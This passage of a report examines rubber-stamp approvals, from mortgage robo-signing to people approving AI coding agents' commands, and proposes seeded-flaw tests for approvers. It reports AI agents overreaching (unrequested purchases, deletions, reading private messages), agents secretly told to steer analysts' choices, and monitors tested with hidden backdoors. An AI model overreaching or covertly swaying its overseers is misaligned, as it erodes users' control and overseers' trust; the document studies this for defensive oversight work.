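More than a decade later, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that federal agencies checked whether boards followed the rules but still had not assessed how well their reviews protected people. About 1,800 organisations ran some 2,300 boards. Menikoff's former office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. Even at four a year, visiting every organisation once would take about 450 years. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. Independent boards reviewed 48% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012.

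The GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure how effective boards are, and suggested fictitious protocols as one option. The agencies consulted experts in 2023 and 2024 but didn't adopt any new measure. The GAO still marked the recommendation as implemented because the discussions met its intent.

There has been more progress on inspections. The FDA calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times as many as it could manage. It now plans to inspect the independent boards at least once every five years, because they review about half of the research it regulates but had made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. In December 2025 the health department said that staff cuts were slowing its own work on the recommendations.

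### Four hundred affidavits a day

Ethics boards decide on a few hundred studies over several years. At the approval step involved in the 2010 mortgage scandal, one person might approve that many documents in a day.

In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a lender must go to court before it can *foreclose*, or take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. An employee of the lender typically swears an *affidavit*, a written statement that the lender holds the mortgage and the borrower is behind on payments. Judges routinely decided these cases from the documents, without a trial, so they relied heavily on the employee having checked the figures.

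In autumn 2010, allegations emerged that employees were "robo-signing" affidavits, or signing them without checking them. The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which insures many mortgages, then examined the five largest companies that serviced those loans. According to HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), between October 2008 and September 2010 the five companies claimed more than $4.1 billion from the government on 34,357 foreclosed homes in the jurisdictions reviewed.

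The leader of Ally Financial's foreclosure team testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day, and up to 10,000 a month, without looking at the supporting documents. Signing 400 in an eight-hour day would leave 72 seconds for each, even if he did nothing else.

Some people at Wells Fargo signed even faster. HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that several signers admitted to signing as many as 600 documents a day, or one every 48 seconds over an eight-hour day. In March 2008, a manager emailed signers telling them to sign by noon the documents they received at nine, and encouraged them to set aside 30 minutes for it. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning, so those who kept to 30 minutes spent less than 18 seconds on each.

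Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* describes a Bank of America manager whose log showed 67,908 signatures in two years. That is 93 a day if she signed seven days a week, or roughly 136 if she worked about 250 days a year. One manager at the bank said she spent two or three minutes on each document, reading the first paragraph and then finding the place to sign. That paragraph wouldn't have told her whether the debt was right, however long she spent on it.

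Signing times this short make a proper review very unlikely. The investigators also interviewed 22 signers at Wells Fargo, and most said they verified only that their name was typed correctly. A few checked the figures, but they signed very few affidavits.

### What happened when somebody checked

A Wells Fargo manager wanted to prove that her department was understaffed, so she and her staff began to read and verify every affidavit before signing it. She planned to do this for two weeks, but within a few days the backlog was so large that her superiors noticed and ordered her to go back to signing without reading.

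This is better evidence than the signing times because it shows what the same people did when they actually reviewed the documents. The process couldn't run at the required speed if they did real reviews. Signers had already told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload, so the managers hadn't simply failed to notice. The bank had responded by cutting the time allowed for processing an affidavit from between five and seven days to one or two.

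There is less evidence that the affidavits were wrong. At Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, the HUD Office of Inspector General found amounts of debt that were unsupported or mathematically inaccurate, so errors had definitely got through at both banks. At Wells Fargo, the investigators looked at 21 loans and found that nobody had verified the affidavit for any of them. Fourteen of those loans ended with the government taking over the home, but some or all of those 14 borrowers may have owed exactly what the affidavit stated. The sample was also too small to estimate a percentage for the whole bank, and it wasn't selected in a way that would allow such an estimate.

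Nobody can therefore calculate from these findings how many people lost homes they should have kept. The approvals were still rubber stamps, because most of the signers interviewed at Wells Fargo had checked only their own names.

### Names and titles that meant nothing

Each of these affidavits carried its signer's name, and often a senior job title. Many signers at Wells Fargo were a "vice president of loan documentation", a title the bank had given them so that they could sign, with no other duties or authority. One had worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another on a factory production line. Most said that nothing in their education or earlier work had prepared them for the task, and the bank didn't train them for it until October 2010.

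On paper, the bank had therefore done what the combined answer recommends. But nobody had defined what the holder needed to know or given her time to learn it, and she could not realistically refuse.

Requiring a second signature, from a notary, didn't prevent rubber-stamping either. A notary has to watch the person sign and confirm their identity, but notaries at Wells Fargo told the HUD Office of Inspector General that they stamped documents without seeing anyone sign. Some stamped unsigned pages or lent their stamps to others. Employees notarized up to 1,000 documents a day. The bank's timetable made proper witnessing impossible, because the notaries received the documents at 12:30, after the signers had finished.

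Two Bank of America employees testified that they had complained about the notary process and that managers had told them to carry on. One of the managers said she didn't recall hearing such concerns. Staff at both banks had noticed the problem years before regulators did but could not stop it.

### The banks' replies and the settlement

The inspector general didn't ask the banks to comment on its findings, because the banks were negotiating with the Justice Department. Its reports therefore lack the replies that an audit would normally include. Ally told The Wall Street Journal (2012) that it regretted "possible procedural deficiencies" and that senior managers had acted quickly once they knew about them. JPMorgan Chase declined to comment.

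Wells Fargo was slow to cooperate. It gave the investigators a list of 14 signers and notaries but at first allowed interviews with only five. It said it withheld the other nine because they had reported questionable practices to its own lawyers. It later allowed those interviews on condition that its managers and lawyers were in the room. The investigators eventually learned of 35 people and interviewed 33.

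In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the Justice Department and the attorneys general of 49 states. More than $20 billion was for borrower relief, such as reducing what borrowers owed. The settlement also set rules for affidavits. Signers had to have personal knowledge of what they swore to, and had to have reviewed reliable evidence that the borrower was in default. The companies had to train signers, and an independent monitor was to check that the companies complied.

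Wells Fargo had introduced training and told its staff to verify the figures by the time investigators reviewed its new procedure, but the investigators still weren't satisfied. The same people were signing, and they compared each affidavit with a screen of compiled figures rather than with the bank's underlying records. A signer could now catch a typing error in the affidavit, but she would still swear to a figure that was wrong on the screen.

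## How carefully people approve what AI agents propose

Like the signers at Wells Fargo, programmers who work with AI agents approve things all day, usually while trying to concentrate on something else. We know more about their approvals than about most others because their software records every answer and researchers can insert a request that anyone paying attention should refuse.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

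In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and it may have counted differently the second time.

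Many users had turned off some approval requests. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approved certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% figure doesn't include commands that ran without a request, so the total share that ran without anyone objecting was even higher.

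Anthropic thinks many users are "clicking through reflexively". That may well be right, but as with Elena and Frank, we can't tell from the approval rate without knowing what share of requests should have been refused.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic avoided this problem by running an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

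The vendor recorded each tester's answer. Anthropic also tried the same commands on *auto mode*, a setting in which an AI classifier decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
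|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Unlike the usage data, the experiment directly estimates how often people detect flawed proposals. Testers should have refused every one of these commands, so the share they refused is their estimated detection rate. With this many testers, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the estimate by more than about two percentage points. In total, 910 people approved a flawed command.

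The result also makes the refusals in everyday use look less reassuring. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. Out of a million requests, they would stop 136 dangerous commands, but at a 3% rejection rate they would refuse 30,000 requests in total. Nearly all their refusals would have some other cause, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach, so the rejection rate could double without users stopping any more dangerous commands.

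People also seem to refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. Testers refused about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's performance didn't change. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Those who reached their fiftieth request may have been clicking fastest all along.

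The testers would also have added little as a second check on the classifier. They refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic published these results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most Claude Code users. In late October it began extending the change to most of its other Claude apps. The company had a commercial reason to want the change, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval gets more done. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more code changes. The company also chose which results to publish. The article doesn't show the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

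The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In its March article, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of auto mode had blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. If the August version was similar, the classifier was distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones, not just blocking a lot of commands.

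But the earlier version did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, letting through 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. An attentive user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she agreed to. The August experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which were probably easier for the classifier to catch.

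The testers were working in a borrowed test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have read commands less carefully than someone who could lose a month of her own work. But they also knew they were being observed, which usually makes people more careful. Pistillo and colleagues think that tests with planted flaws plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in real life, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The study can't show which of these two effects was larger.

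One dangerous command per person also isn't enough to measure anyone's skill. Perhaps one tester in seven would have caught every such command and the rest none, or perhaps each tester had a one in seven chance of catching one. A company could test its staff and choose approvers who notice dangerous commands in the first case, but in the second that wouldn't help and it would have to change the task.

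Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

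This evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that the classifier catches clearly dangerous commands more often than a typical user does. The March article cautioned that auto mode did not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article still recommends that people review those changes themselves. It is unknown whether specialists do much better, and Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable test of AI companies' own safety reviewers.

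### Why people refuse plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so the people who approve nearly every command are willing to reject some of what the agent proposes.

The most likely reason is that users can judge a plan more easily than a single command. A user knows what she wants the software to do, and the agent explains its approach in ordinary language. To judge a command, she may need to know what an unfamiliar option does or which files a pattern will match. She has also usually approved the overall task by then, so each command looks like a step she has already agreed to.

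Refusing a plan is also easy, because the agent hasn't done any work yet and the user can tell it what to change. Refusing a command interrupts a half-finished job, and she may have to work out an alternative herself. Plans come up less often than commands, too, so she has less chance to get into the habit of approving them.

Plans may also deserve rejection more often than individual commands do. An agent that misunderstands a request will probably produce a bad plan, but most of the commands in that plan are harmless on their own. And a user who sends a plan back twice before accepting it adds two rejections to the total, although she has made only one decision. At a 39% rejection rate, there are about 64 rejections for every 100 plans accepted, and many of them could be ordinary editing.

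So the 39% is good evidence that people read plans, but weak evidence that they catch dangerous ones. A user might reject a plan because she dislikes the proposed layout and miss that it also deletes her backups. Nobody has yet published a version of the command experiment that hides a serious flaw in a plan. Such an experiment would be well worth doing, because a release proposal to senior management is much more like a plan than a command.

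### When an assistant does more than it was asked

Most people don't write code, and the agents they use will ask about purchases, messages and private files. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how 113 Americans from outside the software industry handle such requests. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and errands.

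The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the request. For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet and read the user's private messages. The descriptions were in plain language and the same for everybody.

Each participant worked under one of three systems. The first asked them about every action. The second asked only about actions that an AI model had selected in advance as needing approval, which were all seven cases of overreach and three necessary actions. In the third, participants first wrote their own rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could allow that kind of action, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time.

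| | Asked about every action | AI model chose what to ask | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Requests to overreach** | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| **Requests approved** | 96 (40.3%) | 142 (46.1%) | 133 (66.8%) |
| **All overreach that went ahead** | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who wrote their own rules had the worst protection, mainly because they rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask for approval, and when it asked, they mostly said yes. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group did so automatically.

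Yan warns against concluding that writing rules made people approve more. Participants who had forbidden a type of action never received requests for it, so the most cautious answers are missing from the 66.8%. For instance, ten of the 35 had forbidden access to private information, so the question about private messages went only to people who had already shown they were more open to it.

The last row of the table avoids this problem by counting every overreaching action, whether or not anybody received a request. Even if we treat each automatic block as a refusal, 60.4% of these actions went ahead under people's own rules. The gap between the people using their own rules and those who decided on everything is too large to put down to chance. The gap with the second group is less certain once Yan corrects for the number of comparisons.

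That still doesn't show why the third system did worse, because it differed from the others in several ways at once, including when people made their decisions and which actions ran without a request. Perhaps choosing "ask me first" made participants feel that they had already been careful, but the study didn't collect their reasons. They reported feeling in control, but so did the other two groups.

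Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because people with their own rules approved more of the overreach despite receiving fewer requests (about 11 on average, compared with 18 for those who decided on everything). This doesn't contradict the decline Anthropic found, because that appeared over much longer sessions. The result suggests that sending people fewer requests isn't enough to make them careful.

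Approving overreach also isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to object to. Without that action, the three approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. The other approvals are harder to excuse, especially when they contradict what participants said about similar situations before the simulation. In the group with its own rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for things they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

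The people who decided on every action did best. They refused about 60% of the overreach and only 6% of the necessary actions, so their approval was a real but imperfect check. Anthropic's testers caught less than a quarter as much. The plain descriptions probably helped, as did the high share of requests that deserved a second look, seven in 18. Staying alert for one bad request in a thousand is much harder. Yan's participants also had an easier job because the whole exercise took about 11 minutes and none of the money or messages were real.

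### Agreeing with the agent 86% of the time

In these two studies, people knew when they were giving approval, but an agent can also influence a decision long before anyone asks for approval. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment on this that Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published in October 2026.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes the study's design. Fifty analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices between two reasonable methods, such as two ways to measure a farm's productivity, and recommend whether to expand the programme.

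The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour an option they had picked at random. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and give way if the evidence went against it. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* compares the random choice to a coin toss.

Analysts agreed with the agents 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agents had had no influence. We would expect 86% agreement if the agents had determined 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the other 28% independently, agreeing by chance on half of those. The influence was strong on all four choices, for which Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports agreement rates of 81% to 92%.

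Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for either side. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. It is normally good to change one's mind after hearing a good argument, but a random draw had decided which argument these analysts would hear.

Most of them didn't seem to notice the agent's influence. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as the rest. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% used at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where it came from. This is awkward for anyone who wants approvers to write down their reasons, because a thoughtful paragraph in the approval log may come from the agent that made the proposal.

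The experiment doesn't show that experts accept bad work. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no error, and the agents weren't allowed to mislead anyone. Analysts might have resisted a seriously flawed option more. The researchers also strengthened the agents' preferences to make the influence measurable, so an ordinary agent would probably push less hard. They tested only one task.

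The agents had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent had favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it had favoured something else. With only 50 analysts, that gap could be chance. By this stage the analysts had numerical results to compare with a fixed threshold, which left less room for persuasion. A release approver with a clear safety threshold might be harder to sway for the same reason, although an agent that had helped choose how to measure the risk could already have influenced the result.

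Working with an agent may have had benefits too. Another 11 analysts chose to work without one. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the others, and six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 with an agent. But the 11 had less experience on average, so we can't credit the whole difference to the agent.

### Who still reads the code

If a classifier approves an agent's commands, a person's main chance to refuse comes when the agent hands over its finished work. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and by morning they have code changes ready for engineers to review. Somebody has to *merge* each proposed change, called a *pull request*, into the shared code, so merging can be an approval gate too.

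*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined how people review pull requests in open-source AI projects, whose records are public. It compared pull requests at 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with those in the three quarters up to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

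The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the spring of 2026 than in early 2024. By then, 17% of pull requests had visible traces of AI use. The true share must be higher, since many people who use AI leave no trace.

About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review from someone other than the author, the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. Review did decline for accounts that submitted at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter, usually with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024. By 2026 the share had fallen below 30%, or to around 40% in projects that were active throughout.

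But a review counts even if the reviewer clicked "approve" without reading anything, so Bodkin and colleagues also counted comments on particular lines of code. Reviewers of AI-assisted changes wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines as reviewers had in 2024. For changes without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%.

Fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean that reviewers had become lazier. If a contributor submits 2.8 times as much code and each line gets 46% as many comments, the total number of comments rises by about 30%. This estimate is rough because the two figures don't cover exactly the same changes, but it suggests that people were commenting at least as much as before and that the amount of code had grown faster than the number of comments.

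The decline may also have innocent explanations. AI-written code may contain fewer of the small style errors that used to attract comments, and AI reviewers may now point out problems before a person looks. Bodkin and colleagues call the trend only "suggestive" of reduced attention. Their data cover only merged changes, so they can't show how often reviewers rejected a change or how many flawed changes got through.

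Practices inside AI companies may differ from those in open-source projects, but some people who work at these companies describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague said there was no real choice but to have another copy of the model read what the first had produced. These are two people's impressions, and neither claimed to speak for the whole company.

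People who rely on agents to write code may also become less able to review it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading code and finding errors.

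## How to test an approval and make it more careful

Anthropic had planted the dangerous commands, so it could measure how many its testers missed. A company can test its approvers in much the same way, by hiding *seeded flaws* (defects placed on purpose) among real proposals and counting how many the approvers catch.

### How to run a seeded-flaw test

To test Ruth during her last year as release approver, her company would first have needed realistic flaws, usually best drawn from its own past mistakes. For example, somebody might have run a safety test on an older version of the model or left the worst results out of a summary. Each flaw should be one the gate is meant to catch, and a competent colleague should confirm that Ruth could find it in the file she receives. Some flaws should be hard to spot, because a test with only obvious ones would overstate how careful she is.

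Ruth can know that the company runs tests, as long as she doesn't know which proposals contain the seeded flaws. These test proposals should reach her at random times and from the people who normally send her proposals, so a few of those people have to know about them.

The company also has to make sure that nothing harmful happens if Ruth approves a proposal with a seeded flaw. With a coding agent this is easy, because the screen can display one command while the computer runs another. With a release, the testers need a later hold that stops the proposal whatever Ruth decides. At least two people should keep a full list of the seeded flaws. Otherwise, a flaw could end up in a real product because the only person who knew about it was on holiday.

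Before the test starts, the company should write down what counts as a catch. If Ruth sends back a proposal over a missing budget and never notices the seeded flaw, she stopped it by luck. The company should also count how many sound proposals she refuses, since an approver who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

If she catches 45 of 60 seeded flaws, her estimated detection rate is 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%, and the company should publish that range next to the estimate. If it had seeded only eight flaws and she had caught six, the estimate would still be 75%, but the range would be 41% to 93%, which includes both poor and excellent performance. Making the 63% to 84% range half as wide would take about 240 flaws.

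The result also helps to estimate how many real flaws got through. Say Ruth refused 30 real proposals that year, and a later check confirmed that 24 of them were flawed. If she catches 75% of flaws, there were about 32 flawed proposals, so she approved eight of them. Using the two ends of the range, the estimate is between five and 14. This assumes that real flaws are about as hard to find as seeded ones. They may well be harder, because nobody confirmed beforehand that a competent reader could find them.

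### What happened when airports did this

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security screening at US airports, has long run such tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes a system that projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real passengers' bags. The officer at the screen should spot the threat and call for a search. If nearly everyone spots an image, TSA may replace it with a harder one, and if hardly anyone does, TSA may check whether it is unrealistically difficult. Officers who score below a target must take more training.

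TSA was less careful with the results. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of airports reported none. TSA blamed new X-ray machines that didn't work with the software and old ones that couldn't upload their results automatically. It also hadn't looked for national trends in the results it had.

TSA also sends people carrying hidden fake weapons through checkpoints. Local airport staff used to run these tests, and in 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests, so the earlier scores were probably too high. The scores are classified.

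For a 2019 report, GAO watched some tests and found ways that screeners might have known about them. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew because the testers hid every item in the same bag. Screeners passed all the local tests that GAO watched, but failed many tests by visiting teams from headquarters. TSA nonetheless reported the local detection rates to the federal budget office as a measure of performance.

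A separate TSA inspection team had better methods, nearly all of which an AI company could copy. The team chose airports at random, tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because word of a test spreads quickly. It decided before testing which results it would exclude, such as those from officers who had already faced the same item, so nobody could drop inconvenient results afterwards. Its reports also had to give a confidence interval for every detection rate.

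An AI company that tests its approvers by planting flaws should also choose flaws that reflect the risks it worries about most. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios that used the faster PreCheck lanes, but only one of the 30 scenarios in its airport testing programme for 2017 involved such a lane. The company could make the same mistake by planting coding errors, which are easy to invent, when it is more worried about doctored safety evaluations.

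Pistillo and colleagues cite clinical laboratories as another precedent. US laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. This is a weaker check than also hiding which samples are tests, because a laboratory that can identify the tests could take special care with them.

### What Apollo wants AI companies to report

Apollo has already tested AI monitors by inserting failures of varying severity into real records of agents' work, to see which ones Anthropic's auto mode and a similar OpenAI system would miss. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to test people this way too, and to report two figures to the government or in their safety reports.

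One measure is the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. The other is the share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents that people override when the decision is one the company has reserved for humans.

The first figure could look good even if the human reviewers caught nothing. If the monitors flagged 98% of the seeded flaws, the company would report that at most 2% got through. The reviewers might not even see a seeded flaw, because people at Anthropic read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. If those were chosen at random, the monitors would have to flag about 2,000 seeded flaws for one to reach a person. To test the reviewers, the company would have to put flaws directly into the 50 or so transcripts they read each week. At two flaws a week, it would take 30 weeks to reach 60.

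The second figure is more useful for judging approvals because it measures only what people do. But, as in Ruth's test, it needs to appear alongside the share of sound proposals that people override. Someone outside the company should also choose the flaws, or at least inspect them, because a company that sets its own test can make it easy.

### When approvers expect a test

Approvers who suspect a test may catch more than they normally would. If Ruth can tell which proposals are tests, she may take care only with those, and her score will be misleading, as the local scores at airports probably were. If any proposal might be a test, she has a reason to be careful with all of them. Her score is then a fair estimate of how much she catches for as long as the tests continue, and the tests also make her better at her job.

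A company can find out which of these is happening by having outsiders run some of the tests, as the TSA did. If approvers do much worse on the outsiders' tests, they have probably learned to recognise the in-house ones.

Seeded flaws can also outnumber real ones. In the example above, Ruth's files contain 60 seeded flaws and about 32 real ones in a year, so roughly two-thirds are fake. She may start to assume that anything alarming is a drill. The company should therefore make her report every flaw as if it were real, and tell her only afterwards which ones it seeded.

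Approvers may resent being tested, particularly if they could lose their jobs over a bad result. Retraining, which TSA requires after a failed covert test, seems a better response than dismissal. People who fear a test have more reason to learn how to recognise it, and a few missed flaws are weak evidence about anyone's ability.

### Decisions that are too rare to fake

With only one Risk Report every three to six months, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would need 15 to 30 years to reach 60 tests, even if every report were a test. They would also notice at once if a test used a made-up model. Pistillo and colleagues propose seeded flaws for decisions of this kind, but they don't explain how to get around these problems.

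A company could instead plant a flaw in one of the many evaluations behind a report, and correct it before anyone signs. This would show whether anyone notices the flaw before the report reaches the two approvers at the top, though it would mostly test the staff rather than the approvers. Or the company could give the approvers an invented case and tell them it is an exercise. This can show whether they find the flaw and know how to stop a release, but not whether they would refuse a real launch that the company had already announced.

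Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which may suit rare decisions better. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help, as in a thesis defence. They must understand its design and behaviour thoroughly and know its main findings well, but they needn't explain a model's inner workings if nobody in the field can. If they fail, they must stop developing that work and hold any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. A unit that kept failing would lose its authority to release anything.

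Bodkin and colleagues have researchers in mind, but an auditor could question approvers in the same way. She might ask Ruth which result worried her most and what would have made her refuse. With somebody who makes four decisions a year, the auditor would learn more from the answers than from a percentage. But these questions test only what an approver knows. David would pass easily because he had found the flaw in his proposal, yet he signed anyway.

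Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme at frontier AI companies that requires this kind of understanding for work to continue, so there is little evidence on how well it would work. They expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

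### Reviewing approved proposals again

In a *blind re-review*, a second person examines some of the proposals Ruth has already decided on, without knowing what she decided. The sample should include a few refusals so that the second reviewer can't assume she approved everything. Any flaws the review finds are real, because it uses actual proposals instead of invented ones.

Having a second reviewer recheck a sample of approvals is much better for finding bad approvers than for measuring good ones. Frank approved 970 proposals, 172 of them flawed, so a perfect second reviewer would find about 17 flaws in a tenth of his approvals. Only one of Elena's 970 approvals was flawed, so a tenth of hers would probably contain none. Real second reviewers also miss things, and if they rely on the same summaries as the first, they will tend to miss the same things, so agreement between the two would prove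 very little.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies also trace known defects back to see how much review each one had received. They expect this to take more effort than their other measures of how automation affects oversight. This method also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, so a company with poor checks might appear to have few defects.

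### Making up your mind before seeing the answer

A test only measures how carefully people approve things, so a company with bad results also has to change how those people work. The experiments described so far weren't designed to compare the usual remedies, so the evidence for most of them is indirect.

One remedy is to have the approver write down her own view before she sees the recommendation. Pistillo and colleagues, citing the economists Aghion and Tirole, say that people in charge tend to ratify what others have prepared for them. An approver who has already formed a view may resist this better. But in the Anthropic experiment, analysts who had stated a preference first still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. A written view at least leaves a record of the switch, so an auditor can ask what caused it.

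Forming an independent view of everything also takes a lot of time, as Faas, Kerstan and colleagues found in four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (October 2025). The 12 participants had experience of grading work in psychology or computer science. Each group had 20 minutes to check an OpenAI model's grades for 82 answers to test questions, or about 15 seconds per answer. The organisers had asked them to oversee the AI, but most began to grade the answers themselves and compare their marks with the AI's.

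Participants found this slow and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them fall back on their old exam-grading habits. Others felt they owed it to the students to have a human assess their work. Another looked for answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from people.

The groups then designed a better screen. Two of the four left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and included only a button for finishing the whole task. Another idea was to separate finding errors from fixing them. All four groups wanted to sort the answers and concentrate on some of them, such as those of students who had only just failed.

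Faas and colleagues conclude that overseers need a clear idea of their role, and that the controls on the screen affect how they see it. An "accept" button next to each answer encourages people to regrade everything. But design changes involve trade-offs. Showing overseers how many answers they haven't checked may overwhelm them, and restricting what they can do may clarify the role but make it feel less meaningful. Some participants wanted an AI with a human or animal character that they could talk to, which might make the work more pleasant but also lead them to trust the AI too much.

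This was a small study of how people experienced the task, and it doesn't show whether the new screens would help anyone catch more errors. Removing the "accept" button would be risky at an approval gate. If an overseer checks 20 answers and presses "finish", the other 62 grades take effect without anyone examining them. That may be acceptable for low-stakes tests, but the university couldn't claim that a person had approved each grade. The participants' first instinct, to regrade the answers, was reasonable because regrading is a good way to find wrong grades, but regrading all 82 at two minutes each would have taken nearly three hours.

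### Fewer gates, written reasons and rotation

If there isn't enough time to check everything, a company can require approval for fewer things and allow more time for each. Whether this helps depends on which approvals it keeps. Suppose three of the caseworker's 60 daily cases are flawed. If she spends eight minutes on each case and catches 40% of flaws, she stops 1.2 flawed cases a day on average. With 20 minutes for each of 24 cases, she might catch 80%. If the company can pick out the riskiest cases, so that two of the flawed ones are among the 24, she stops 1.6. If it picks them at random, she stops slightly less than one, which is fewer than before. The extra time also helps only if she uses it, and Yan's study suggests that fewer requests don't by themselves make people careful.

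Requiring written reasons for approvals as well as refusals gives approvers less incentive to say yes just to save effort, but they can copy their reasons from the proposal. It would be better to ask for something the proposal doesn't contain, such as which figure the approver checked against the original data and what she found.

Rotation means moving approvers between teams or replacing them after a fixed term. An approver who has worked with Omar for four years may trust his summaries out of habit, or find it awkward to refuse him. A newcomer has neither problem, but she doesn't know which promises he has broken. Frequent changes at the top of British defence projects show how turnover can weaken accountability. A company with several approvers can get much of the benefit of rotation by keeping them in their posts and regularly changing which teams each one deals with. It could then use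 seeded flaws to see whether they catch more in work from teams that are new to them.

### Why two approvers can each rely on the other

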